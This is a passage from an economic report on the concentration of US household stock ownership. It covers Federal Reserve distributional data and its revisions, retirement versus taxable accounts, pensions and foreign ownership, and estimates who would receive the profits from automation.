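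The top 1 percent held 50.9 percent of household-owned stock, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) puts that holding at $32.89 trillion, which implies a total for all households of about $64.6 trillion. In the table, the dollar figures for the next 9 percent come from the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles* (2026), which republishes DFA data. The shares of net worth come from *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The averages assume 135 million households.

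| Households, ranked by net worth | Stock | Share of household stock | Average per household | Share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | $16.2 trillion | 25.0% | $120 million | 15.0% |
| Next 0.9 percent | $16.7 trillion | 25.9% | $13.8 million | 17.5% |
| Next 9 percent | $24.0 trillion | 37.2% | $2.0 million | 36.4% |
| Next 40 percent | $7.3 trillion | 11.4% | $136,000 | 28.8% |
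| Bottom 50 percent | $0.4 trillion | 0.6% | $5,500 | 2.3% |

Stock is distributed more unequally than wealth as a whole. The top 1 percent has about a third of all net worth but half of the stock. It has 36.5 percent of all financial assets, which include bank deposits, bonds and pensions as well as stock, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Stock makes up about 55 percent of the top 1 percent's net worth and 9 percent of the bottom half's. If share prices rose 10 percent and nothing else changed, net worth would rise by about 5.5 percent for the top 1 percent and 0.9 percent for the bottom half.

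The most recent quarter had a similar but larger rise. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, stock held by the next 9 percent grew by $3.45 trillion, or about $284,000 per household, while stock held by the bottom half grew by $60 billion, or about $890 per household. Rising prices probably account for most of both increases, and new purchases account for some.

### How the Federal Reserve divides the national total

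Fed economists combine two sets of data. The Financial Accounts of the United States give the total value of each asset that households own every quarter, but don't show which households own it. The SCF records what individual families own, but only every three years. *Introducing the Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* (Batty, Bricker and colleagues, 2019) presents the method for combining them, and the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* breaks it into three steps.

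Staff first match categories, because the survey and the national accounts define some assets differently. Suppose a family tells an SCF interviewer that it owns a plumbing business worth $2 million. In the national accounts, the business counts as corporate equity if it is a corporation and as a separate kind of asset if it isn't. Staff have to sort the family's answer by the same rule.

Fed staff then estimate each group's holdings in the quarters without a survey. Suppose the SCF puts a group's stock at $1.0 trillion in one survey and $1.6 trillion in the next, three years later. A straight line between them would add $50 billion a quarter. Staff improve on this with other quarterly data that tend to move with the group's holdings. If those data fell for a year and then rose sharply, the estimates would dip and recover too, while still reaching $1.6 trillion in the final quarter. For quarters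 after the latest survey, staff extend the same relationships forward, with no later survey to correct the estimates if they drift.

Finally, the Fed calculates each group's share and multiplies it by the national total. If the adjusted survey data gave the top tenth $44 trillion out of $50 trillion, its share would be 88 percent. With a national total of $64.6 trillion, the Fed would credit the group with $56.8 trillion. An error in the national total therefore changes every group's dollar amount by the same percentage but doesn't affect the shares, while an error in the survey carries over into the shares.

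The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are forecasts, made 15 quarters after the 2022 survey. The Fed published them on September 18, and the 2025 survey came out three weeks later. The Fed released the 2022 survey on October 18, 2023, and the accounts updated with its data about two months later, on December 15. If the Fed keeps to that schedule, the first accounts to use the 2025 survey would appear in December 2026, soon after the national totals due on December 10.

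Until then, the shares don't reflect the families who stopped owning stock between the two surveys. That probably has little effect on the top tenth's share, because most of those families seem to have had small accounts, but it could change the bottom half's share a good deal, because that group owns so little stock in total.

### What counts as stock

The DFA's category "corporate equities and mutual fund shares" covers private corporations as well as publicly traded ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026). A family that owns an incorporated chain of car dealerships owns stock in this sense, even though its shares aren't sold to the public. The category excludes unincorporated businesses, such as many partnerships and sole proprietorships. The Fed labeled these "private businesses" until June 2026, when it changed the label to "unincorporated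 businesses" because "private" wrongly implied that private corporations were included.

Wealthy households own most private companies, so including these companies in the category probably raises the top tenth's share. Its share of listed stock alone may be a few points below 88 percent. The category also includes mutual funds that hold bonds, though money market funds are counted separately. These differences make the category an imperfect match for the stock in an S&P 500 fund, but they don't change the general result.

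The total also covers only households. Foreign investors, pension funds and insurers own a large part of American companies. In January 2024, Axios corrected its article *The rich now own a record share of stocks*, which had described the top tenth's share of household stock as its share of the whole stock market.

The Fed splits retirement savings between categories. In 401(k)s and other defined contribution plans, the worker's payout depends on how the investments perform. The Fed counts balances in these plans as pension assets, so the 88 percent excludes the stock in them.

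The 88 percent probably includes stock held in individual retirement accounts (IRAs). The Fed builds its pension figure from the plans of private employers, the federal government, and state and local governments. Its definition doesn't mention IRAs, which belong to individuals and aren't part of any employer's plan. Liverance describes the 88 percent as covering stock "outside pensions and retirement accounts", which would exclude IRAs. If IRAs are included, "outside workplace plans" is a more accurate description.

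### The 93 percent figure

People still cite a much higher figure, 93 percent. Axios published it in January 2024 and credited the Financial Times with noticing it first. The newest accounts at that time ran through the third quarter of 2023 and were the first to use the 2022 survey.

On March 22, 2024, the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it had distributed several assets in the 2022 survey, including corporate equities and mutual funds. After the correction, St. Louis Fed data put the top 1 percent's share for the third quarter of 2023 at 49.1 percent and the next 9 percent's at 37.6 percent. Together they held 86.7 percent, down from 93 percent before the correction.

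The uncorrected data put the wealthiest tenth's share of stock at 93 percent. The correction lowered it to 87 percent and nearly doubled everyone else's share, from 7 percent to 13. The Fed described the effect on total net worth as modest, which is consistent with a mistake in a few financial assets.

### The bottom half's share fell from 1.1 percent to 0.6

In the June 2026 release, the bottom half held 1.1 percent of household stock in the first quarter, according to the St. Louis Fed. Three months later, the reported share for the second quarter was 0.6 percent. The two figures make it look as though poorer households sold almost half their stock in one quarter, during a boom.

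The Fed had revised its earlier figures. The September release puts the bottom half's holding at $314 billion in the first quarter, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). That would be 1.1 percent of the total only if all households together held $28.5 trillion, but the next 9 percent alone held $20.6 trillion and the top 1 percent held more than that. In the new data, the bottom half's first-quarter share was therefore already about 0.6 percent. Its holding rose by 32 percent in dollars between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 27 percent for the next 9 percent.

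The 2025 survey is an unlikely cause, because the Fed published it only in October. A change to the national totals could also be the cause. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026), released a week before the DFA update, counted hedge funds separately for the first time. The accounts had credited households with any stock that no other sector was known to hold, including stock held by American hedge funds, so moving that stock elsewhere shrinks the household total.

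A smaller total can't explain the revision by itself, because it would have reduced every group's dollars in the same proportion. For the last quarter of 2025, the revision lowered the next 9 percent's holding by 3 percent, from $21.4 trillion in St. Louis Fed data from early June to $20.8 trillion in September, but it lowered the bottom half's by roughly half. The shares must also have changed, either because staff changed how they match survey answers to national categories or because they changed the forecasting models. A model change had a similar effect in June 2023, when the Fed dropped some of the data series that fed its models and mainly lowered the estimated wealth of poorer groups in recent quarters.

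The revision also explains part of the difference between the 87 percent that Axios reported for the top tenth earlier in 2026 and the newer figure of 88 percent. In the June data, the next four tenths held 11.6 percent and the bottom half held 1.1 percent, which left 87.3 percent for the top tenth. The newer figure is about 0.8 points higher, and about 0.5 points of that matches the cut to the bottom half's share.

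Whether the bottom half's share is 1.1 or 0.6 percent makes little difference to the income its households would get from automation. If automation added $500 billion a year to the income from stock, the average household in the bottom half would get about $81 a year under the old share and $44 under the new one. The choice has a large effect on headline ratios, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any error in it. Duprey's ratio, in which the top 1 percent owns 88 times as much stock as the bottom half, would be about 46 with the old share. (This 88 is unrelated to the top tenth's 88 percent.) The bottom half also has 50 times as many households as the top 1 percent, so the average household in the top 1 percent owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

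### Counting stock in workplace plans

Including stock in all retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82 percent. Liverance attributes this figure to a calculation by 24/7 Wall St., a financial news site, from the 2025 SCF. The drop makes sense, because wealth is less concentrated in workplace plans than in brokerage accounts. The bottom half holds 5.2 percent of the money in defined contribution plans, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). That is roughly nine times its share of other stock.

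The size of the drop is plausible too. Suppose that a fifth of all stock were in workplace plans and the top tenth held 58 percent of that part. Its overall share would be

0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 58 = 82 percent.

Those two inputs are invented, and other pairs would give the same answer. Besides treating workplace plans differently from the DFA, the 82 percent figure describes 2025 instead of mid-2026 and comes directly from the survey, without using a forecast or national totals.

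The share also depends on whether families are ranked by income or by wealth. Based on the 2022 survey's figures on ownership rates and average holdings, the tenth of families with the highest incomes held about 71 percent of all stock, including stock in retirement accounts. An article that refers only to "the top 10 percent" can mean this group or the wealthiest tenth, and the two groups' shares of all stock differ by about ten percentage points.

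The 82 percent figure is better for estimating who would receive automation's profits because it includes the stock in workplace plans. In the earlier example of an extra $500 billion a year, owners outside the top tenth would get about $1,400 each using 82 percent, compared with roughly $1,000 using 87 percent. Households in the top tenth would get about $30,000 each instead of $32,000.

The result of the accounting rule depends heavily on which ownership estimate is used. Suppose the bottom nine tenths of households bear only half of the wage losses, an assumption that favors them, and pay 15 percent tax on their added capital income. Even if they own 18 percent of the relevant stock, automation must raise capital income by 3.3 times as much as it lowers wages for them to break even. The multiple is 4.9 if they own 12 percent, and 8.4 with the mistaken 7 percent.

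### The trend since 1989

The Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) begin in the third quarter of 1989, when the top 1 percent held 42.7 percent of household stock. According to the St. Louis Fed's data up to early 2024, that share rose to 50.8 percent in 1995, fell to 39.3 percent in 2001, recovered to 49.4 percent in 2007, peaked at 52.4 percent in 2019, and fell to 48.8 percent in 2022. It has since risen to 50.9 percent.

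All five of those turning points fall in the third quarter of a year when the Fed ran its survey, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The estimates probably run fairly smoothly from one survey to the next, so any turn that happened in between shows up at the survey date. The actual peak may have come in 2018 or 2020. A few changes do appear between surveys, such as a dip in early 2009, but a move of a few tenths of a point from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a real change.

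The next four tenths held 17.2 percent of the stock in 1989, according to the St. Louis Fed. Their share peaked at 21.2 percent in 2002, fell to a low of 11.0 in 2019, and was 11.6 in early 2026. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives the most the top tenth could have held, which was 82.8 percent in 1989, 78.8 in 2002 and 89.0 in 2019. Its actual share was lower by whatever the bottom half held, about one point in recent years before the September revision. The top tenth's share has therefore risen by around six points since 1989, when it was already above 80 percent.

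Most of that increase went to the top 1 percent, whose share rose by eight percentage points. The share held by the next 9 percent fell slightly, although their holdings grew from $811 billion to $24 trillion, without adjusting for inflation.

The ownership rate rose over the same period, and in 2024 Axios called the market both more unequal and more democratized than ever. The contrast is a little overstated, because much of the growth in ownership took place inside 401(k)s, which the DFA's stock category leaves out. If middle-income savers sold their mutual funds and put their next ten years of savings into workplace plans, their group's share of the category would fall even if they owned as much stock as before.

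A rising market doesn't by itself increase the top group's share of stock. If all households held the same index fund and its price doubled, every holding would double and each group's share would stay the same. A rising market does increase the top group's share of total wealth, because stock is a larger part of what it owns. Axios quotes three academics who reached that conclusion from a study of long-term trends. The top group's share of stock changes when some groups buy more than others, when rich and poor households own different companies, or when households move between groups.

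The decline from 2019 to 2022 fits the first of these. As the jump in direct ownership brought in new shareholders, the top 1 percent's share fell by 3.6 points, 1.5 of which went to the next four tenths. Since 2022 some of the newcomers have sold and the top share has recovered, though the recovery is mostly a forecast and the 2025 survey may change it.

### The Gini coefficient for stock

The Gini coefficient condenses a whole distribution into one number. It is 0 when every household owns the same amount and approaches 1 when a single household owns everything. To calculate it, rank the households from the smallest holding to the largest. Let *p* be the proportion of households counted so far and *L* the proportion of stock they own together. With data for groups,

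*G* = 1 − Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁) × (*L*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the groups from the bottom up. In the DFA data for mid-2026, the bottom 50 percent own 0.6 percent of the stock, the bottom 90 percent own 11.9 percent, the bottom 99 percent own 49.1 percent, and the bottom 99.9 percent own 75 percent. The five terms of the sum are 0.003, 0.050, 0.055, 0.011 and 0.002, which add up to 0.121. The Gini coefficient is therefore about 0.88. The same calculation for net worth gives 0.75.

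The true coefficient for stock is higher than 0.88. The calculation assumes that all households within a group hold equal amounts, and it ranks households by net worth instead of by stock. If the less wealthy half of each group held a quarter of the group's stock, the coefficient would rise to 0.90. Ranking households by stock would raise it further, because families with no stock would move to the bottom, including well-off families whose money is all in property. Estimates above 0.9 are therefore consistent with the Fed's data.

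A Gini coefficient this high partly reflects how many families own no stock. If the 56 percent of families with stock all held identical amounts, the coefficient would still be 0.44. But giving everyone a small account would hardly reduce it. In the earlier example of ten households, the coefficient is 0.87 both before and after the four households without stock receive $100 of stock each.

The coefficient also doesn't show where the inequality lies. Two countries could both score 0.9, one because a very small group owns nearly everything and the other because the richest fifth owns everything in fairly unequal portions. The shares in the table are more useful for working out who receives a given amount of profit.

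### Estimates from tax records

Economists can also estimate top wealth from tax returns. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman did this in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016) using capitalization, which infers the value of assets from the income they produce. For example, if taxable stock pays dividends averaging 2 percent of its value, a family that reports $20,000 in dividends probably owns about $1 million of it. Applying a similar multiplier to each type of income, they estimated that the top 0.1 percent held 22 percent of all wealth in 2012, up from 7 percent in 1978.

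Estimating wealth from reported income can go wrong because it assumes that everyone earns the same return on the same type of asset. Suppose bonds and deposits pay 1 percent on average, so the method counts each dollar of interest as $100 of assets. A rich family with $1 million in corporate bonds at 4 percent reports $40,000 of interest, and the method credits it with $4 million. *Top Wealth in America* (2023), by Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, allows returns to differ between richer and poorer families. It estimates that the top 0.1 percent held roughly 15 percent of wealth in 2016, far below the share that equal returns would imply.

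In the DFA, the group's share was 15 percent in mid-2026, when the top 1 percent's share of wealth was the highest on record. The DFA's figure for 2016 was therefore probably somewhat below Smith, Zidar and Zwick's, though much closer to theirs than to the earlier estimate. The DFA also match Smith and colleagues' finding that the 9 percent just below the top 1 percent hold more wealth than either the top 1 percent or the bottom 90 percent.

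Both approaches have trouble measuring stock held by the very richest. A founder whose company pays no dividends, and who never sells a share, reports no income from those shares even if they are worth billions. The SCF excludes the 400 richest Americans by design, so estimates based on it need another source for their holdings. The tax method also has trouble with retirement accounts, because their earnings don't appear on a tax return until the owner takes money out.

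Much of the dispute is about bonds, deposits and private companies, and about how wealth is divided within the top tenth. A tax on only the richest 0.1 percent of households, about 135,000 of them, would raise much more if they held 30 percent of the stock than if they held 20. But if the difference came from the rest of the top tenth, the other nine tenths of households would still hold 12 to 18 percent.

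## Stock in retirement accounts and in taxable accounts

A share of Microsoft pays the same dividend in a retirement account as in an ordinary brokerage account, but the type of account determines when the owner can spend the dividend and how much tax they pay on it. For a family that loses wages to automation, the timing can matter as much as the amount, because gains it can't withdraw until the owner is 59½ won't help pay the rent now.

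### Four routes to stock

In a 401(k), or the similar 403(b) at schools and nonprofits, part of each paycheck goes into investments that the worker usually picks from a list. Many employers add a matching contribution. These are defined contribution plans, so the worker receives all the investment gains and bears all the losses. In a traditional plan, the worker pays no income tax on contributions, dividends or gains until withdrawing the money. Withdrawals are then taxed as ordinary income, including the part that came from stock gains. Withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur a 10 percent penalty as well, but someone who leaves an employer at 55 or later can withdraw from that employer's plan without it.

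A worker pays income tax on contributions to a Roth account, then owes no tax on contributions or gains withdrawn after age 59½, as long as the account is at least five years old.

Individual retirement accounts (IRAs) come in the same two versions. A saver can open one without an employer and empty it at any time by paying the tax and the penalty, whereas a 401(k) normally lets current employees under 59½ take money out only as a loan or for hardship. In 2026, a worker under 50 can put $7,500 into an IRA and $24,500 into a 401(k). IRAs still hold more money, with $18.2 trillion at the end of March 2026 according to the Investment Company Institute, compared with about $9.8 trillion in 401(k)s, calculated from its figures. Much of the IRA money came from 401(k)s, moved by workers when they changed jobs or retired.

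A defined benefit pension pays a retiree an amount usually based on salary and years of service, and the employer bears the investment risk. The pension fund pays no tax on its dividends and gains, but the retiree pays ordinary income tax on each payment.

The owner of a taxable account also bears all the gains and losses but can sell on any trading day. Dividends count as income in the year they arrive, and gains count when the owner sells. The federal tax rate on gains from shares held for more than a year is 0, 15 or 20 percent depending on income, and high earners pay a further 3.8 percent. An owner who never sells pays no tax on the gain, and neither do the heirs, because the tax code treats them as having bought the shares at their value on the date of death. Equitable Growth's *New research finds capital gains are highly concentrated and hardly taxed* estimates that Americans accrued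 $116 trillion in capital gains between 1954 and 2021 and reported less than 20 percent of that on tax forms. Owners may still sell and pay tax on some of the rest.

### What is left of a $10,000 gain

Suppose a worker's shares in a fund rise in value by $10,000. She is in the 22 percent income tax bracket and expects to stay there in retirement. If she lost her job at 45, her income would fall into the 12 percent bracket, where the tax rate on long-term gains is generally zero. The table shows what she or her heir would keep after federal tax.

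| Account | She spends it at 65 | She spends it at 45, after a layoff | An heir in the 22 percent bracket spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional 401(k) | $7,800 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Roth 401(k) | $10,000 | $7,800 | $10,000 |
| Taxable account | $8,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If she withdraws at 45, she loses 12 percent of the traditional account to income tax and 10 percent to the penalty, the same 22 percent total she would pay at 65. Her Roth gain loses its tax exemption because she withdraws it too early. The taxable account is the best one to have in a layoff, although Congress favors it least for retirement saving.

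The traditional 401(k) looks worse in the table than it is, because the table leaves out the tax break on contributions. Suppose the worker sets aside $10,000 of pay and the investment doubles. In the traditional account, the $10,000 becomes $20,000, and she keeps $15,600 after 22 percent tax. In the Roth, she pays the tax first, invests $7,800 and also ends up with $15,600. In the taxable account, she also invests $7,800 after tax and it grows to $15,600, but she owes 15 percent on the $7,800 gain and keeps $14,430. Yearly tax on dividends would lower that a little further.

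In effect, the government already owns 22 percent of her traditional balance. The SCF and the DFA count such balances before tax, so they somewhat overstate what workplace savers own. A family with $100,000 in a traditional 401(k) has about as much to spend as a family with $78,000 in a Roth.

When automation raises the value of an existing traditional account, the family has already taken its deduction and pays ordinary income tax on the whole increase on withdrawal. The accounting rule's 15 percent tax rate is therefore about right for a typical workplace saver, who will probably pay 12 or 22 percent in retirement, but too high for Roth savers and for wealthy owners who never sell.

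### How household stock divides

No official table splits household stock into retirement and taxable accounts, but the split can be estimated from the Fed's accounts and fund industry data. Workplace plans of the 401(k) type held $14.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of March, mutual funds managed $5.7 trillion of the money in 401(k)s, including $3.3 trillion in equity funds and $1.6 trillion in hybrid funds, which mix stocks and bonds. If hybrid funds are 60 percent stock, about three quarters of the mutual fund money is in stock. The money outside mutual funds may be invested more cautiously, so 70 percent, or $10 trillion, is a reasonable guess for all 401(k)-type plans.

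IRAs had a slightly smaller share of their mutual fund money in equity funds, $4.2 trillion of $7.3 trillion. If 65 percent of all IRA money is in stock, and IRAs grew by about 10 percent in the second quarter, as workplace plans did, then IRAs held around $13 trillion of stock at the end of June.

The DFA's $64.6 trillion of household stock probably already includes the stock in IRAs. Adding workplace plans brings the total to about $74.6 trillion, of which $23 trillion, or 31 percent, is in retirement accounts. The rest includes private companies, which retirement accounts seldom hold. If private companies make up a fifth of the DFA figure, retirement accounts hold about 37 percent of all other household stock.

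The share of stock held in retirement accounts is somewhat higher in the SCF, which leaves private companies out of its measure of stock. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of Retirement Account Balances* (2025) reports that about 54 percent of households had a retirement account in 2022, with a mean balance of about $334,000 in 2022 dollars. Averaged over all families, that is $181,000. If two thirds of it was stock, the average family had $121,000 of stock in retirement accounts, or 43 percent of its roughly $284,000 of stock. By either method, more than half of household stock is outside retirement accounts.

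A much-quoted 2016 estimate from the Tax Policy Center seems to contradict this, putting only about a quarter of US corporate stock in taxable accounts and 37 percent in retirement accounts. The Center's researchers, Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin, started from the Fed's total for all US corporate stock, $22.8 trillion. Quartz reports that the Fed attributed 50.3 percent of it to households. Rosenthal and Austin then removed stock in retirement and college savings accounts, stock belonging to nonprofits, and stock in companies whose profits are reported on their owners' tax returns. That left $5.5 trillion, or 24.2 percent of the total.

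Later estimates were similar. Burman, Clausing and Austin (2017), in *Is U.S. Corporate Income Double-Taxed?*, put the taxable share at about 30 percent, down from over 80 percent in 1965. Rosenthal and Mucciolo, in *Who's Left to Tax?*, estimated that it fell from 79 percent in 1965 to 27 percent in 2022, and from 81 to 28 percent for publicly traded stock alone. The difference between 24 percent and 27 percent may come from revised data, so it isn't good evidence that the decline has reversed.

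These percentages are lower than the household estimate mainly because they are shares of all US stock, including stock that foreigners and nonprofits own. Even within the household part, the 2016 estimate has about three dollars in retirement accounts for every two in taxable ones, the reverse of the estimate from the Fed's accounts. The retirement share is higher partly because the Tax Policy Center counts defined benefit pension funds as retirement accounts and, unlike the DFA, leaves out many private companies and all foreign stock.

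The Tax Policy Center's figure is more useful for tax policy because, as Rosenthal and Mucciolo point out, a government that wants to raise more from shareholders can collect it from only a relatively small group of taxable accounts. The household estimate better shows who would receive automation's profits, because it leaves out pension funds, whose gains mostly don't reach their members.

### Who holds retirement savings

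In the 2025 SCF, 65.1 percent of working-age families had a retirement plan, up from 64.4 percent in 2022 (Beren 2026, *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%*). Working-age families are those whose head is 64 or younger. The Fed counts them as having a plan if they have an IRA, a workplace account, or a defined benefit pension from a current or former employer, so a family with a small, forgotten IRA counts the same as one that contributes the maximum to a 401(k) every year. The share was 66 percent where the head was 35 to 44 and about 70 percent where the head was 45 to 64.

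Ownership of retirement accounts has grown most among families under 35. The share with a workplace account or an IRA rose from 42 percent in 2016 to almost 50 percent in 2025. Lower-income families also made up a growing share of participants under 35 over the past decade, which narrowed the gap in participation between income groups at that age. Automatic enrollment probably helped. Beren cites Fidelity data in which it accounted for 56 percent of new participation in nonprofit employers' plans.

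Among all workers, participation in retirement plans still varies widely with income. Tax records for 2020 reported by the Investment Company Institute (2026) show that 67 percent of workers aged 26 to 64 took part in a plan, directly or through a spouse. The rate was 24 percent for those with income under $20,000 a person and 89 percent for those with $100,000 or more. The institute argues that this is consistent with the reasons people give for saving, and young or low-paid workers may well have more urgent uses for the money. The gap is also partly due to employers that offer no plan. In March 2026, 28 percent of private industry workers had no plan available, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retirement benefits were available to 72 percent of private industry workers*.

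Balances are more unequal than participation. In the 2022 SCF, participants in the bottom half by income had a mean balance of $54,700, down from $66,600 in the previous survey, while the top tenth had $913,300, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Retirement Participation Is Up* (2026). As with stock holdings, new savers with small accounts may explain the fall. Alicia Munnell of Boston College drew a gloomier conclusion from the survey in *Federal Reserve Has Disappointing News on Retirement Saving*, which was that older, high-income households with a 401(k) had gained and everybody else had lost.

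In the 2025 survey, 54.9 percent of families had a retirement account, and the median balance among them rose 11 percent, to $106,000 (Revell 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*).

The next table uses the DFA to divide the money in workplace accounts by household wealth in the second quarter of 2026. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Total Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 90th to 99th* and its companion series for the top 0.1 percent, the next 0.9 percent, the next 40 percent and the bottom half. The averages again assume 135 million households.

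| Households, ranked by net worth | Money in workplace accounts | Share of the total | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | $0.16 trillion | 1.1% | $1.2 million |
| Next 0.9 percent | $1.50 trillion | 10.5% | $1.2 million |
| Next 9 percent | $6.18 trillion | 43.3% | $509,000 |
| Next 40 percent | $5.67 trillion | 39.7% | $105,000 |
| Bottom 50 percent | $0.76 trillion | 5.3% | $11,200 |

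The top 0.1 percent has no more stock in retirement accounts per household than the 0.9 percent just below it, although it owns about nine times as much other stock. The likely reason is that annual contribution limits for accounts such as 401(k)s don't rise with wealth.

Defined benefit pensions are spread a little more evenly. The wealthiest tenth held about 45 percent of the value of promised pensions in the first quarter of 2026. That total combines 38.6 percent for the 90th to 99th percentiles, from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the 90th to 99th*, with the Fed's figures of 5.0 percent for the next 0.9 percent and 1.6 percent for the top 0.1 percent.

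### Do retirement accounts spread ownership?

The *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), from the fund industry's trade group, the Investment Company Institute, reports that 74 percent of households have tax-favored retirement savings. InvestmentNews' *Middle-income Americans riding to retirement readiness with mutual funds, says ICI* (2025) reports that the share of middle-income households with mutual funds rose from 43 percent in 2005 to 57 percent in 2025, and that 86 percent of fund owners were saving for retirement. The Employee Benefit Research Institute found that among families in the middle 60 percent by net worth, retirement assets grew as a share of financial assets in every demographic group between 1992 and 2022.

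Adding the $10 trillion of stock in workplace plans to the DFA's household stock lowers the top tenth's share from 88 percent to about 84 percent, assuming every group invests 70 percent of its workplace-plan money in stock. That is close to the 82 percent that comes directly from the SCF. The share of the next four tenths rises from 11.4 to about 15 percent, and the bottom half's share rises from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

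IRAs must also have lowered the top tenth's share, but the 88 percent figure probably includes IRA stock. If the top tenth holds 65 percent of IRA stock, which is a guess, it holds about 94 percent of the stock outside all retirement accounts. The two kinds of retirement account together would then lower its share by around ten points.

They probably did less than that to spread ownership, because some of these families would have bought the same funds in a brokerage account if 401(k)s and IRAs didn't exist, though the effects of automatic enrollment suggest that many others would not have.

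Workplace accounts mostly benefit households in the middle. If automation added $500 billion a year to the income from stock, counting these accounts would raise the average gain from about $1,060 to $1,400 a household for the four tenths between the bottom half and the top tenth. In the bottom half, it would rise from $44 to $90, which would hardly make up for one lost day's pay.

Wealth in workplace accounts became more evenly spread in the 1990s and then more concentrated again. In the same DFA series, the top tenth's share fell from 57 percent in 1989 to 45 percent in 1998, as 401(k)s spread through the workforce. By 2022 it was back to 57.5 percent, and it was 55 percent in mid-2026. The bottom half's share peaked at 9.4 percent in 1995 and has since fallen to 5.3 percent. More people have accounts than in the 1990s, but balances have grown faster for people who earned more and contributed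 for longer.

### Why pension members don't get the gains

Suppose a state promises a retired teacher $36,000 a year and its pension fund holds $50 billion in stock. Automation lifts profits, and the stock gains 20 percent. The fund gains $10 billion, but the teacher still receives $36,000 a year. The gain reduces what the state has to pay into the fund in later years, so it goes to taxpayers, or to whoever benefits from the state's other spending. In a company plan, the gain goes to the company's shareholders, and most of it ends up with the wealthiest tenth.

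Some pension members do benefit when stock rises. Wisconsin's public pension system adjusts retirees' payments according to investment returns, and unions sometimes win better benefits when a fund has a surplus. Members of a badly underfunded plan are also somewhat safer when stock rises, because their employer is less likely to cut benefits or go bankrupt owing them money. When stock falls, the employer has to make up the loss, which protects members.

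Pensions therefore protect retirees well against a crash but give them little of the gains from a boom. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Retirement Assets Data*, using the Fed's accounts, puts the total in US retirement plans at $45.1 trillion at the end of 2024. That total includes the pension funds, so a claim that workers own that much capital, or would share in its profits, counts gains that go to their employers.

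### When the paycheck stops

Workers buy stock in workplace accounts with money from their wages, a weakness that would matter most if automation displaced many of them. A worker who loses her job stops contributing and loses the employer's match. She can't put savings into an IRA instead unless she or her spouse has earned income.

A laid-off worker may also lose some or all of her employer's match, because many plans let workers keep it only after several years on the job. In a mass layoff, federal rules generally require a plan that loses more than about a fifth of its members to let the affected workers keep the full match. A laid-off worker with a 401(k) loan usually has until the next tax deadline to repay it, or the balance counts as a withdrawal.

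Suppose a 40-year-old has $100,000 in her 401(k), and each year she contributes $6,000 and her employer adds $3,000. If her stock earns 5 percent a year after inflation, she will have about $768,000 at 65. If she loses her job to automation now and never contributes again, the $100,000 will grow to $339,000. If she also withdraws $20,000 to live on, she will keep $15,600 after tax and the early-withdrawal penalty, and the account will reach only $271,000.

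Higher profits would help her, but they would have to be much higher to restore her retirement savings. Her account would need to earn about 8.5 percent a year for 25 years to reach $768,000 without further contributions or withdrawals. Even that would not replace any of the wages she lost in the meantime.

Some workers are drawing on their retirement accounts early even though unemployment is fairly low. Hardship withdrawals in Vanguard's 401(k) data rose in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Americans’ 401(k) balances hit record levels in 2025*. Median balances still rose 27 percent that year. Wider access to hardship withdrawals may explain some of the increase in withdrawals, as may automatic enrollment, which brings in workers with less cash to fall back on.

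From 2027 the federal government will pay a matching contribution, the Saver's Match, directly into the retirement accounts of lower-paid savers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector*. Workers have to contribute first to get it, so someone with no wages would receive nothing.

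## Which capital would earn the returns, and who owns it

The accounting rule depends on a group's share of the capital that earns automation's returns. This report has so far used household stock as a rough proxy for that capital. But American families own only part of American companies, so other owners receive much of the profit. Some of the profit may also go to owners of assets that an ordinary stock fund barely holds, such as private AI companies or land next to a power plant.

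### Owners who are not American families

Foreign investors, the largest of the other owners, held $22.2 trillion of US stock at the end of June 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts. Estimates of their share range from 18 to 42 percent, mostly because each estimate includes different things.

The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026), an annual survey of stakes too small to control a company, gives the lowest estimate of the foreign share of US equities: 18.3 percent in June 2025, up from 11 percent in 2008. Its total for US equities includes both the stock that investment funds hold and the funds' own shares, which counts the same companies twice and understates the foreign share. Removing fund shares and foreign companies from the Fed's figures leaves $92.7 trillion of stock in American companies, of which $77.6 trillion is in companies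 listed on an exchange.

The highest figure includes foreign direct investment, meaning stakes of 10 percent or more. Siemens, a German company, owns a US subsidiary outright, which doesn't count as holding listed American stock. If Siemens automates an American factory, the profit still goes to the owners of Siemens. Rosenthal and Mucciolo include such subsidiaries and leave out S corporations, which are private companies whose owners report the profits on their own tax returns.

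| What the estimate counts | Date | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|
| Company stock and fund shares together (U.S. Treasury) | June 2025 | 18% |
| US companies, each counted once (from Fed data) | June 2026 | 24% |
| Listed US companies (from Fed data) | June 2026 | 29% |
| Listed US companies (Rosenthal and Mucciolo) | End of 2022 | 32% |
| Listed and private companies without S corporations, plus foreign-owned subsidiaries (Rosenthal and Mucciolo) | End of 2022 | 42% |

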